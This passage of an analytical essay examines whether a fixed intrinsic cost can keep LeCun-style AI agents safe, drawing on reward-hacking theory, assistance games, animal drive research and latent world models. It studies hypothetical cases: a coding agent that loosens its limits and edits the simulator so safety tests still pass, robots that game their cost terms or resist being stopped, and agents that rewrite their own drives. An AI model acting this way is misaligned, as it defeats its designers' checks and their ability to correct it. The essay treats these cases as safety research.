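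The definition is very strict, though, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy misjudges only policies the agent would never find. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a proxy that gives that outcome a low score does little harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical test, in which an agent hacks its proxy only if its true reward falls below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving. If the base policy for the warehouse is to leave the original layout alone, only the bottom row of the table counts as hacking.

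### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a safe objective must contain. An outcome in their model can be an agent's entire sequence of future observations. The true reward, r*, scores each outcome from −1 to 1. Nobody can write r* down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy, r̂. The agent knows how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

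The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures the designer's work as the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. If the designer conveys the proxy through a message of fixed length, whether code or human ratings, the message must be at least that many bits long.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- V₀, the contemporary value, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was.
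- V̄, the primordial value, is the best expected true reward when a highly capable agent optimises an objective chosen without such knowledge. If a random neural network scored the robot's camera images, the robot might rearrange the world to produce the images with the highest scores.

They expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. A catastrophe is any performance below a safety threshold V†, which lies between the two. The danger therefore comes from competence, since an incompetent agent is useless but fairly harmless.

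Their main theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best uninformed objective. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two probabilities are:

d(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

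The remaining term, p, describes how attainable outcomes are. A capable agent aiming for a given outcome has some chance of being able to bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances across all outcomes. A safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If each outcome has a 1 per cent chance of being attainable, the designer needs about 100 safe ones on average.

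The table shows what the theorem requires for a safety threshold of 0.5.

| V̄ + σ̄/2 | p | d | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 4 bits | 400 bits |
| 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 4 bits | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power −1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 500,000 bits | 62 terabytes |

A designer could easily supply the first amount and probably the second. The theorem rules out a safe objective in practice only if both inputs are extreme, and Marklund and colleagues think they are. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, picking one out would take about 10 bits, however long its description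 is.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned it is bad to crush a worker's left foot would then learn nothing about the right foot. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with the same reward. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a group. The paper argues that p would still be tiny, using a case where either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

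That case seems unrealistic for broad groups. "An ordinary shift in which nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable robot can nearly always reach at least one of them, so p is close to 1 and the factor of a billion disappears. How much the result matters therefore depends on whether human values divide outcomes into a few broad groups or a vast number of narrow ones, and the theorem does not establish which.

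Marklund and colleagues give a persuasive example in which a coding agent must reduce outages on a power grid and keep its software passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually patch any particular failure, but think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

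### Why the theorem covers an intrinsic cost

Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that produced it. LeCun's cost fits this definition because every term scores a predicted state, and actions affect the total only by changing those states. It still fits when the guardrails are counted at every step, since an outcome can be an entire history.

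The alternative is a deontological objective, which scores actions directly. For example, developers might train an agent to copy what people do. LeCun's policy module also learns by copying, but from a planner that chose its actions based on their predicted results.

An immutable cost also matches the theorem's assumption that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. LeCun's planner fits less well with the assumption that the agent knows exactly what its policies will lead to, because it relies on a learned world model that makes mistakes. This makes it less capable than the agent in the theorem, though LeCun hopes to narrow that gap.

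The theorem also requires that the set of outcomes the agent can bring about contain no information about what people value. Real environments don't meet this condition. People built the warehouse to suit themselves, so its walkways are evidence that they want to walk there. A trainable cost term could be updated with that evidence, unlike a cost fixed in advance.

### Restricting actions or capability

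One reply is to limit what the agent may do. A hard constraint on predicted states still rules out plans by their predicted outcomes, so it remains consequentialist. But a constraint on actions, such as a top speed or a maximum grip force, applies whatever the robot predicts. Skalse and colleagues include constrained learning among the alternatives to optimising a reward alone. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, if none of the permitted actions can do much damage, even optimising a random objective leaves the world nearly as good as before. V̄ then rises towards V₀, and the information needed for safety can shrink to almost nothing.

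This may be enough for a slow robot with a weak arm. It is much harder for an agent that writes software or talks to people, because the same message can be harmless or ruinous depending on who receives it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot cannot over-optimise if it leaves every attribute missing from its objective unchanged. But designers who forgot about walkways would still need a way to tell the robot to leave the walkways unchanged.

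Another option is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. It then chooses new probabilities that maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the starting probabilities)

λ sets the optimisation pressure. If one policy scores 0.5 higher than another on the proxy, λ = 2 makes the agent about 2.7 times as likely to choose it, and λ = 20 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. The theorem states that for any limit on the designer's information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected true reward above V₀. The only other condition is that some of the starting policies may in fact be better than others.

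An imperfect objective can thus do some good if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation pressure exist. It doesn't show designers how to find them or guarantee a large gain. Developers already limit optimisation in rough ways when they keep a model close to its pretrained behaviour or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues accept that such limits also reduce what AI can achieve, and a company that relaxed them might get more useful work from its agents until something went wrong.

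### Objectives that people revise

In 2019, LeCun answered that people must be able to update objective functions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute missing from its objective only to gain more of one the objective includes. People give the robot an objective covering the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Any small improvement in the robot's score is then also an improvement for people.

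In the warehouse, an extra unit of storage or charging is at first worth about three times as much as an extra unit of walkway, so a cost that ignores walkways is the right one to start with. Once the robot reaches the even layout, all three are worth the same, and people should stop it. They have to notice in time, and the robot must not prevent them from intervening. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

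*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers another guarantee, for a proxy reward that people correct through feedback. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that optimises the corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

Russell's alternative to the standard model is the assistance game, in which the machine tries to satisfy people's preferences but starts out unsure what they are. It revises its estimate of them based on what people do, including their requests and commands. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people would value its plan at 10 and a 40 per cent chance that they would value it at −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If it first lets a supervisor who knows the true value switch it off when the plan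 is bad, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −10, and the expected value rises to 6. A machine that was certain the plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by waiting for the supervisor.

The robot's incentive to wait depends on the supervisor's judgement. If the supervisor makes the right choice only half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better by going ahead. Russell lists human irrationality, changing preferences and conflicts between people among the open problems. A machine might also influence people to want things that are easier to provide. Designers also have to write the rule for interpreting human behaviour, and if that rule is wrong and fixed, part of the problem with fixed objectives returns.

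LeCun's architecture could accommodate some of this. A trainable cost term could hold the robot's current estimate of what people want, and a hardwired submission term could give it a reason to accept correction. But then only part of the cost would be fixed, and the robot's safety would depend partly on the trainable term, which people can change.

### Testing an agent on requirements it has not seen

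Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) are more hopeful in *Alignment via Generalization*, though they do not expect anyone to write a complete objective. They propose that designers write many separate requirements, train the agent on some and test whether it also meets the others. Alignment then becomes a question of generalisation, a learner's ability to do well on cases outside its training set.

Each requirement consists of a loss function that scores mistakes, a range of situations in which it applies and a limit on the average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary roads and another rare hazards. Once the car meets the first, driving even more like a human on ordinary roads cannot make up for hitting an obstacle. Training on a single average loss across all situations would allow that trade, because hazards are too rare to affect the average much.

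The method gives precise guarantees for testing. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and designers want to show that the agent exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on at most 1 per cent of requirements. They draw 600 new requirements at random and test the agent in 35 new situations for each, or 21,000 in total. An agent that does not meet this standard has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The designers must choose the agent before testing it, and if they modify it after a failure, they need new requirements for the next test.

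Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements an agent fails. They prove that it produces a combination of models that meets every training requirement on average, if a single model could meet them all by some margin and ordinary training works well enough at each stage. They leave open when models that meet the training requirements will also meet new ones.

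LeCun could use such tests to check a hardwired cost. Engineers could write the guardrails from one set of requirements, then test the agent on another set that they had held back to see what they had missed. This would partly answer the complaint that nobody can list every failure, since the agent would have to meet requirements that its cost didn't include. But the guarantee applies only to the kinds of requirements and situations that the designers sample. The robot can pass all 21,000 tests and still build over walkways if nobody thinks to include them. Even if the requirements are thorough, the guarantee allows the agent to fail 1 per cent of them, which could include the most important ones. A capable planner can also bring about situations unlike any in the tests.

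## Do the inborn drives of animals stay tied to the needs they serve?

Animals are the best available evidence that fixed drives can guide a learner through situations nobody planned for. LeCun likens the intrinsic cost to hunger and pain, and Byrnes cites human kindness to argue that fixed drives need not make an agent ruthless. Both comparisons assume that an inborn drive keeps serving its purpose while the animal learns. Researchers have tested this for decades, mostly on rats and mice, and have found that the same drive can closely track the body's needs in one situation and be unaffected by them in another.

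### Hull's drive-reduction theory

The American psychologist Clark Hull set out the best-known early theory of drives in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). As Yoshida and colleagues summarise the theory, a need is a departure of the body's internal state from its best value, and drive is the process that turns the need into motivation. Whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. A hungry rat that presses a bar and gets food learns to press it again because its hunger falls. Homeostatic reinforcement learning expresses this idea in equations, and LeCun's cost, which he describes as the agent's discomfort, is closely related.

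In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats learned new responses to get a solution of saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no calories. This result conflicts with Hull's view that an animal finds nothing rewarding unless it reduces a drive.

Other experiments tested feeding without taste. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reviews studies in which rats could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs. In some studies the rats never learned to press, and in another they did but got only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would enter the stomach directly, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese.

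Taste alone is not always enough to motivate an animal either. In one study that Berridge describes, rats would not work for nutrients delivered to the stomach or for a taste of saccharin, but they worked for both together.

The most damaging evidence against Hull's theory came from experiments with electrodes. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small current into their own brains. In the 1960s, researchers gave rats free stimulation through electrodes that the rats would also work to activate, and the rats began to eat, drink, mate or care for young. The current was increasing their drives, which under Hull's theory should have made it unpleasant. This counts against the reply, open to Hull's supporters, that rats worked for the current because it switched off some drive. Berridge concludes that hunger and thirst mainly make food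 and water more attractive, and that escape from discomfort explains much less of what animals do.

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that estimates from taste and smell, "possibly erroneously", how far an outcome will reduce its drive. Under this model, saccharin rewards a hungry rat because it tastes like sugar, and milk delivered through a tube rewards it only weakly because the rat tastes nothing. This makes homeostatic reinforcement learning more realistic but loosens the tie between reward and need, since the animal now works for the relief it predicts. LeCun's planner also acts on predictions, which can be wrong even when the drive is perfectly designed.

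### Hunger and thirst neurons that fall quiet early

Since 2015, researchers have been able to observe forecasts of a meal in the brain. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus make a well-fed mouse eat voraciously when researchers activate them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave these neurons a protein that glows when they are active, and recorded the glow through an optical fibre. When a mouse that had fasted overnight got a pellet of food, the signal dropped within seconds, and on average 96 per cent of the drop came before the first bite. The usual view had been that these neurons respond to hormones and nutrients in the blood, and become less active as a meal reaches it.

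Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, used the same method on neurons that make mice drink. In thirsty mice, the activity of these neurons dropped within a minute of the first lick, and the mice stopped drinking when it reached its normal level. Five minutes after the mice got water, their blood was still as concentrated as before.

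| What the mouse encountered | Neurons | Change in signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food | Hunger | Down 37% at 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Hunger | Down 54% at 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter in a closed cage | Hunger | Down 39% at 2 minutes |
| Smell of hidden peanut butter | Hunger | Down 12% at 1 minute, back to normal by 8 minutes |
| Rubber stopper | Hunger | Little change |
| Sight of water | Thirst | No change |
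| Empty water bottle, which it licked | Thirst | No fall |
| Cold, dry metal in the mouth | Thirst | Rapid fall |
| Strong salt water | Thirst | Rapid fall, which reversed after about a minute |

Thirst responds to cold metal, which contains no water, and hunger responds to peanut butter that a mouse cannot eat through a cage, so both drives respond to cues. In ordinary life these cues are useful, because water takes tens of minutes to dilute the blood, and a mouse that kept drinking until then would drink far too much. The thirst neurons also become active when a mouse starts to eat, before the meal has made its blood more concentrated. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes the same early response in a hormone that makes the kidneys save water.

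The body then checks the prediction. Drinking salt water quiets the thirst neurons for only about a minute, and later experiments found sensors in the gut that signal how concentrated a drink is. Hunger neurons become active again if someone takes the food away, and *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* notes that they need confirming signals from the gut to stay quiet after a meal.

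Such checks take time, and an agent could exploit the delay. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the hunger signal completed about 63 per cent of its fall within 15 seconds of food appearing, but took 258 seconds to recover by the same proportion after the food was gone. Suppose the warehouse robot's battery term fell at the first rate when a charger was in view and rose at the second otherwise. By looking at a charger for 15 seconds in every two minutes, the robot could keep the term between about 16 and 44 per cent of its full value while its battery ran flat.

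Mice do not starve this way. The smell of hidden peanut butter soon loses its effect, and Chen and colleagues suggest that mice may learn that hunger returns if they find food but don't eat it. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that hunger neurons also send a slower signal, which keeps the animal eating after the neurons go quiet.

Behaviour still depends on the neurons rather than on the need. When Zimmerman and colleagues used light to silence the thirst neurons of dehydrated mice, the mice did not drink, even though their bodies were still just as short of water. They started drinking again about two minutes after the light went off.

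### Salt hunger and pain

A drive can also produce the right behavior in a situation the animal has never met. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, water about three times as salty as the sea would be squirted into their mouths. A second lever meant sugar water, and a third meant nothing. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

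After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the brain signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without salt water. The rats went to it at once, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before.

None of these rats had tasted salt since the injections, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant. They already knew that the lever predicted salt, and the change in their bodies altered how much they valued it. LeCun's design also separates predicting an outcome from valuing it. If the world model predicts salt at the lever and the intrinsic cost rises with a shortage of salt, the planner will send the agent to the lever the first time it runs short. A critic trained only on days without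 a shortage could easily steer the agent away, because every salty outcome in its training data was bad.

The attraction partly reversed once the rats had recovered their sodium, so it depended on the need and was not just a new habit. The link between the taste and the need also seems inborn. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how the brain combines bodily needs with reward, reports that animals with no experience of strong salt solution drink it eagerly as soon as they run short of sodium.

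However, the drive for sodium is unusually easy to tie to the need it serves. The tongue can taste sodium, and few things taste of sodium without containing it. Hormones also signal a shortage. The injections worked by producing those hormonal signals, so even here the rats were responding to a signal of need.

Pain has a similar advantage, since many of the nerves that produce it respond to heat, pressure or damaged tissue where the harm occurs. Children born without the ability to feel pain often bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones, even when adults have warned them. Learned knowledge of danger is evidently a poor substitute for pain. But pain does not always match injury. A dangerous dose of radiation may not hurt at the time, and many people feel pain in a lost limb for years.

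### Supernormal stimuli

Many drives have to rely on a cue that is only loosely tied to the need, and an exaggerated version of the cue can then be more attractive than the real thing. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied these exaggerated cues, called supernormal stimuli, in birds. An oystercatcher given a choice between its own egg and a much larger artificial one would try to sit on the artificial one. A preference for bigger eggs does no harm in nature, because no oystercatcher lays an egg that large.

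Peanut butter may have a similar effect on mice. In well-fed mice, ordinary food did not change the activity of hunger neurons, but peanut butter reduced it by 24 per cent, even though the mice did not need food. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists human examples, including refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media, and compares them with reward hacking in AI. Byrnes's drugged ward would be a supernormal stimulus for a robot that scores joy and praise.

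A cue can also fail without being exaggerated. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the timing of plant growth shifts, but the caribou still leave at the same day length. The relation between day length and food changed, even though the drive stayed the same and no caribou searched for a loophole in it.

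### Cocaine and a set point that moves

Keramati and colleagues use the homeostatic theory to explain how a drive can become more harmful with use. In their model, cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, probably linked to dopamine's effects in the striatum, a part of the brain. If the variable is below its set point, a dose brings it closer, which the animal experiences as a reward. Each dose also raises the set point a little, and abstinence slowly lowers it again. A heavy user therefore needs more of the drug to reach the higher set point.

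The model explains why rats that could give themselves cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and stable, while rats with six hours a day took more and more, eventually reaching a level 200 per cent above the first group's. In the simulations, the threshold for this escalation is about three hours of access a day. To see why there is a threshold, suppose each hour of access raises the set point by 7 units and each hour without the drug lowers it by 1, though never below where it began.

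| Daily access | Rise during access | Possible fall during the rest of the day | Change from day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 23 | None: full recovery |
| 3 hours | 21 | 21 | None: full recovery |
| 6 hours | 42 | 18 | Up 24 |

Keramati and colleagues predict that if a rat's set point is already high, it would stay high on three hours a day, because the rise and fall would cancel out. They leave this for others to test.

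The model also reproduces how rats respond to punishment, with almost the same settings throughout. When researchers paired cocaine with electric shocks, both groups took less. After the shocks ended, the six-hour rats returned to their old intake within 45 minutes, while the one-hour rats were still taking less cocaine three sessions later. In the model, a rat with a high set point has a stronger need, so it risks an occasional press and discovers that the shocks have stopped.

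These simulations mostly reproduce results the researchers already knew, so their two tests of new predictions are stronger evidence. The model implies that rats with a higher set point should start taking cocaine at smaller doses and reach higher maximum rates. Existing data on 17 rats showed this pattern. The second test used 21 rats and cut the dose from 1 to 0.125 milligrams halfway through a session. Earlier set-point models predicted that the rats would switch directly to a faster steady rate. The new model predicted a brief burst first, as the rats made up the shortfall. The first two gaps between doses were shorter than the later ones, as the new model predicted.

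The evidence is good for rats and cocaine, but it does not prove that a moving set point causes addiction. Berridge objects that addiction often outlasts withdrawal, and he attributes it to a lasting increase in the pull of drug cues. *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) attributes addiction to a fault in learning. Normally a learner stops raising its estimate of a reward once its predictions are accurate. In this model, the drug adds a surge of dopamine that no prediction can cancel. If the surge is worth 1 unit and the learner corrects a tenth of each error, the estimated value of the drug rises by at least 0.1 with every dose, without limit.

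If a moving set point causes the escalation, hardcoding the set point would prevent it, and LeCun would be right to insist that the intrinsic cost be immutable. If corrupted learning causes it, the robot's critic could go wrong in much the same way even with a fixed intrinsic cost. In either case, immutability would not protect against the first dose. Cocaine is rewarding from the start because it acts on the system that computes reward, whatever the body needs.

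### Fasting and contraception

People can also act against a drive that is working properly. Someone who fasts for religious or political reasons still gets hungry, and the hunger still reflects a real shortage of food. The drive remains faithful to the need but no longer determines what the person does, and some hunger strikers have starved to death. Hunger therefore works like a penalty that other motives can outweigh. Breathing is subject to something closer to a hard constraint, because a person who holds their breath for long enough either gives in or faints and starts to breathe again.

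It is less clear what outweighs the hunger during a fast. Byrnes would probably point to other inborn drives, such as the wish for approval and the pride that grows out of it. In that case, fasting is a conflict between fixed drives, which LeCun's weighted sum can easily represent. But the idea of a fast, and the beliefs that make it admirable, are learned. A drive for approval can therefore count fully in favor of a plan that evolution never had a chance to select for or against.

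Sexual desire evolved because it led to pregnancy, but hundreds of millions of people satisfy it while using contraception to avoid pregnancy. They can do this because they have learned how sex leads to pregnancy and can interrupt that step. An animal that knew nothing about conception could not plan to prevent it.

This is a success for the people involved, and evolution had no wishes for them to frustrate. But a robot that approached people from behind to keep its distress term low would frustrate its designers' wishes by separating the term from its purpose in the same way. A better understanding of what causes fear would make such plans easier to find.

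### The brain's steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into a steering part and a learning part. The steering part, which he locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the drives. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, builds the world model and makes plans.

Recent maps of the mouse brain give some support to Byrnes's division between learning and steering. Researchers sorted neurons into thousands of types according to which genes are active in them. They found the greatest variety in the deep regions that Byrnes assigns to steering, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Chen and Macosko argue that a general-purpose learner can grow by repeating the same few units, while each inborn drive or reflex needs its own circuits. They compare the steering part to the code in business software that handles tax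 rules and other special cases.

If they are right, LeCun's short list of drives may be far from complete. But the number of cell types does not show how many of these circuits a robot would need, because many of them control actions such as swallowing, which has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring their division, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence for it. The brain maps are independent evidence of where the variety of cell types lies, but they do not show what it is for.

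Byrnes thinks the brain connects inborn drives with learned ideas through hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one inborn reaction, such as crying, laughing or fleeing. For example, a baby laughs when tickling combines a hint of danger with safety, and the predictor for laughter later learns to respond to jokes. LeCun's critic does a similar job, though in its basic form it predicts only a single number.

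According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, fruit flies provide some support for Byrnes's theory. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send different teaching signals to different parts of a learning centre. The essay also says the details of the theory are far from validated. If the theory is correct, inborn drives keep up with new concepts only with the help of learned parts, which can be wrong.

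The steering part is also less rigid than LeCun's intrinsic cost. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social rank can change the relative strength of an animal's drives. These changes follow inborn rules. The nearest equivalent in LeCun's design would be a configurator with a hardwired rule for setting the weights.

### What carries over to a robot

The animal evidence is most encouraging for drives that have a good sensor and a quick check on whether the action met the need. Thirst has both, and several of the robot's cost terms would too. For example, a battery term could fall when the robot docks, then rise again if no current flows.

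If the distress term wrongly rates a worker as calm, nothing in the robot's body will correct the error, whereas a mouse that drinks salt water soon gets a signal from its gut. The comparison with hunger and thirst therefore supports the terms that keep the robot in working order much better than the guardrails that protect people. A separate check on the worker, such as a heart-rate monitor, might help, but it would be another proxy.

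Drives are also reliable because, over millions of generations, animals whose drives led them to an early death left fewer descendants, in environments that usually changed slowly. Engineers can revise an intrinsic cost much faster, which helps when conditions change, but they have far fewer trials to learn from. Drives also never had to meet the standard that LeCun sets when he calls a design safe by construction, because a drive can spread through a species even if it kills some of the animals that have it.

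Most animals also cannot redesign their own bodies. The rats in Olds and Milner's experiment could stimulate their brains only because someone had implanted electrodes. But some people now take drugs that act directly on their drives. Chen and Macosko discuss GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and act on hundreds of cell populations in the steering part of the brain. Early results suggest that these drugs can reduce addictive cravings. People often have excellent reasons to take them, but their use shows that a learner with enough knowledge can change drives it was born with. An agent that can write software might need much less help to do the same.

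Finally, the steering part has its own sensory input. The superior colliculus, a largely inborn visual system in the brainstem, can detect movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene, even in an animal that has not yet learned what a face is. LeCun's intrinsic cost has no separate sensory input. It takes its input from the latent state, and the agent's own training determines how that state represents a face.

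## Does a fixed cost keep its meaning when the world model changes?

Engineers write LeCun's intrinsic cost once, but the encoder that turns sensor readings into a latent state keeps learning. If further training changes what the numbers in that state represent, the same cost function measures something different.

LeCun lists heat among his suggested drives. Suppose the warehouse robot's latent state has two numbers, heat and light, each on a scale where 0 is average. The encoder turns a hot room with ordinary lighting into (0.9, 0.1), and the intrinsic cost is the first number. Engineers then retrain the world model on a year of new data, and the new encoder turns the same room into (−0.1, 0.9). It has rotated every state by a quarter turn, so the first number is now light with its sign reversed, and the second is heat.

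| Room | Heat | Light | Old encoding | Old cost | New encoding | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, ordinary light | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (−0.1, 0.9) | −0.1 |
| Ordinary heat, bright | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (−0.9, 0.1) | −0.9 |
| Ordinary heat, dark | 0.1 | −0.9 | (0.1, −0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

The new model predicts as well as the old one. If opening a vent will lower the heat from 0.9 to 0.5, both models predict the fall of 0.4, the old one in its first number and the new one in its second. But the unchanged cost now penalises darkness instead of heat, so it would be lower in a brightly lit boiler room than in a dim, cool aisle.

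### A rotation that training cannot rule out

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA, one of the main recipes for training joint-embedding models, leaves exactly this freedom. LeJEPA requires encodings of successive moments to be close together. It also requires the encodings of all scenes to follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, which stops the encoder from giving every scene the same numbers.

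Suppose the world has N independent, normally distributed variables, and each has a correlation of ρ with its own value a moment later. Let z be the true variables now, z′ the variables a moment later and h(z) the encoding. Then

average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N

and the two sides are equal only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or a reflection. For heat and light with ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 0.4, and both of the robot's encoders reach it. An encoder that bent the variables would do worse. For example, a number that tracked the square of heat would have a correlation of only 0.81 with its next value. Rotating the variables costs nothing, because a normal distribution with equal spread looks the same from every angle.

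Two training runs with different random starting points could therefore end at any two rotations. Real latent states also have many more than two numbers, and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses 192. If a random rotation mixed 192 independent variables, heat would on average account for only about 0.5 per cent of the variance in a number that used to measure it.

An encoder that continues training from its current weights might move much less. The theorem covers only the best possible encoders, and nobody appears to have measured how quickly a fixed cost loses its meaning on a model that keeps learning. But the training loss does not correct the encoder once it has rotated.

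The problem may also be worse than it is under the theorem's assumptions. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated two-joint arm. A linear function of the true joint angles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the encodings when the angles were sampled from a normal distribution, but never more than 50 per cent when the images came from an arm reaching for targets. A working robot would collect data of the second kind, so retraining might distort its variables nonlinearly as well as rotate them.

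The encoder can also lose variables. In another experiment, the encoder had fewer than eight numbers to represent a world with eight variables. It kept as many variables as it had numbers and recovered the others poorly. Researchers don't yet know which variables an encoder will keep. If heat is one of the lost variables, no formula applied to the latent state can measure it.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) removes some of the ambiguity for world models that predict the effects of actions. It proves that a suitable training objective recovers each variable separately if the actions change the world in sufficiently varied ways. With d variables, the proof needs 2d + 1 such actions, so heat and light would need five. The encoder may still put the variables in any order and stretch or reverse the scale of each one.

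*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses information about which parts of the observations each variable affects. Suppose heat changes only the robot's thermal image and light changes only its ordinary image, which makes two dependencies. If the encoder blends heat and light into two mixed numbers, each number affects both images, which makes four. The method is designed to find the rotation with the fewest dependencies. It can be applied to an already trained model, so engineers could run it after every update.

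Neither method would repair the robot's heat cost. The new encoder keeps heat and light separate but has swapped them and reversed a sign, which both theorems allow. Someone still has to warm the robot and see which number changes and in which direction.

### What current planners minimise

Most planners that use joint-embedding world models have avoided this problem because they have no fixed drives. In LeWorldModel, the operator supplies a picture of the goal, the encoder turns it into a latent state, and the planner minimises

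C = ‖ẑ(H) − z(goal)‖²

where ẑ(H) is the predicted state at the end of the plan. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, samples more like them and repeats. No term scores the states along the way, so the cost includes neither LeCun's drives nor his step-by-step guardrails.

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) cites a comparison of planner designs by Terver and colleagues, who found that this kind of search worked best with a distance-to-goal cost. Some planners modify the distance. Destrade and colleagues used a learned distance that reflects travel cost, and got their best results when it could differ between the outward and return journeys. In a room divided by a wall with a door, that version raised the standard model's success rate from 55 to 71 per cent for an agent that took small steps, and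 from 89 to 96 per cent for one that took larger steps. In unfamiliar mazes, the success rate rose from 54 to 63 per cent.

Rotation does not change distances. Under either encoder, the hot room in the example is 0.8 away from a room with the same light and heat 0.1. The planner will make the same choice if the new encoder also encodes the goal picture. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the learned latent space gives the same plans and costs as planning with the true variables if rotating the state leaves the cost unchanged, a condition that a cost that reads the first number does not meet.

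These planners' success is therefore good evidence that latent states support planning. It does not show that an intrinsic cost would keep its meaning after the encoder is retrained, because the planners carry nothing over from one encoder to the next.

### Safety constraints on latent states

A latent safety filter, which checks each action a robot proposes and overrides the dangerous ones, is the closest existing method to a guardrail on a latent state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the method for failures that are easy to see in an image but hard to define in code. In the paper, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them.

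The researchers first label camera images as safe or failed and train a classifier, ℓ, that gives failed latent states a negative score. But the arm may already have made a spill unavoidable before any sweets leave the bag. The filter therefore needs a second function, V, which gives the worst score the robot will meet if it does its best from now on:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), highest V(z′) that any action can reach}

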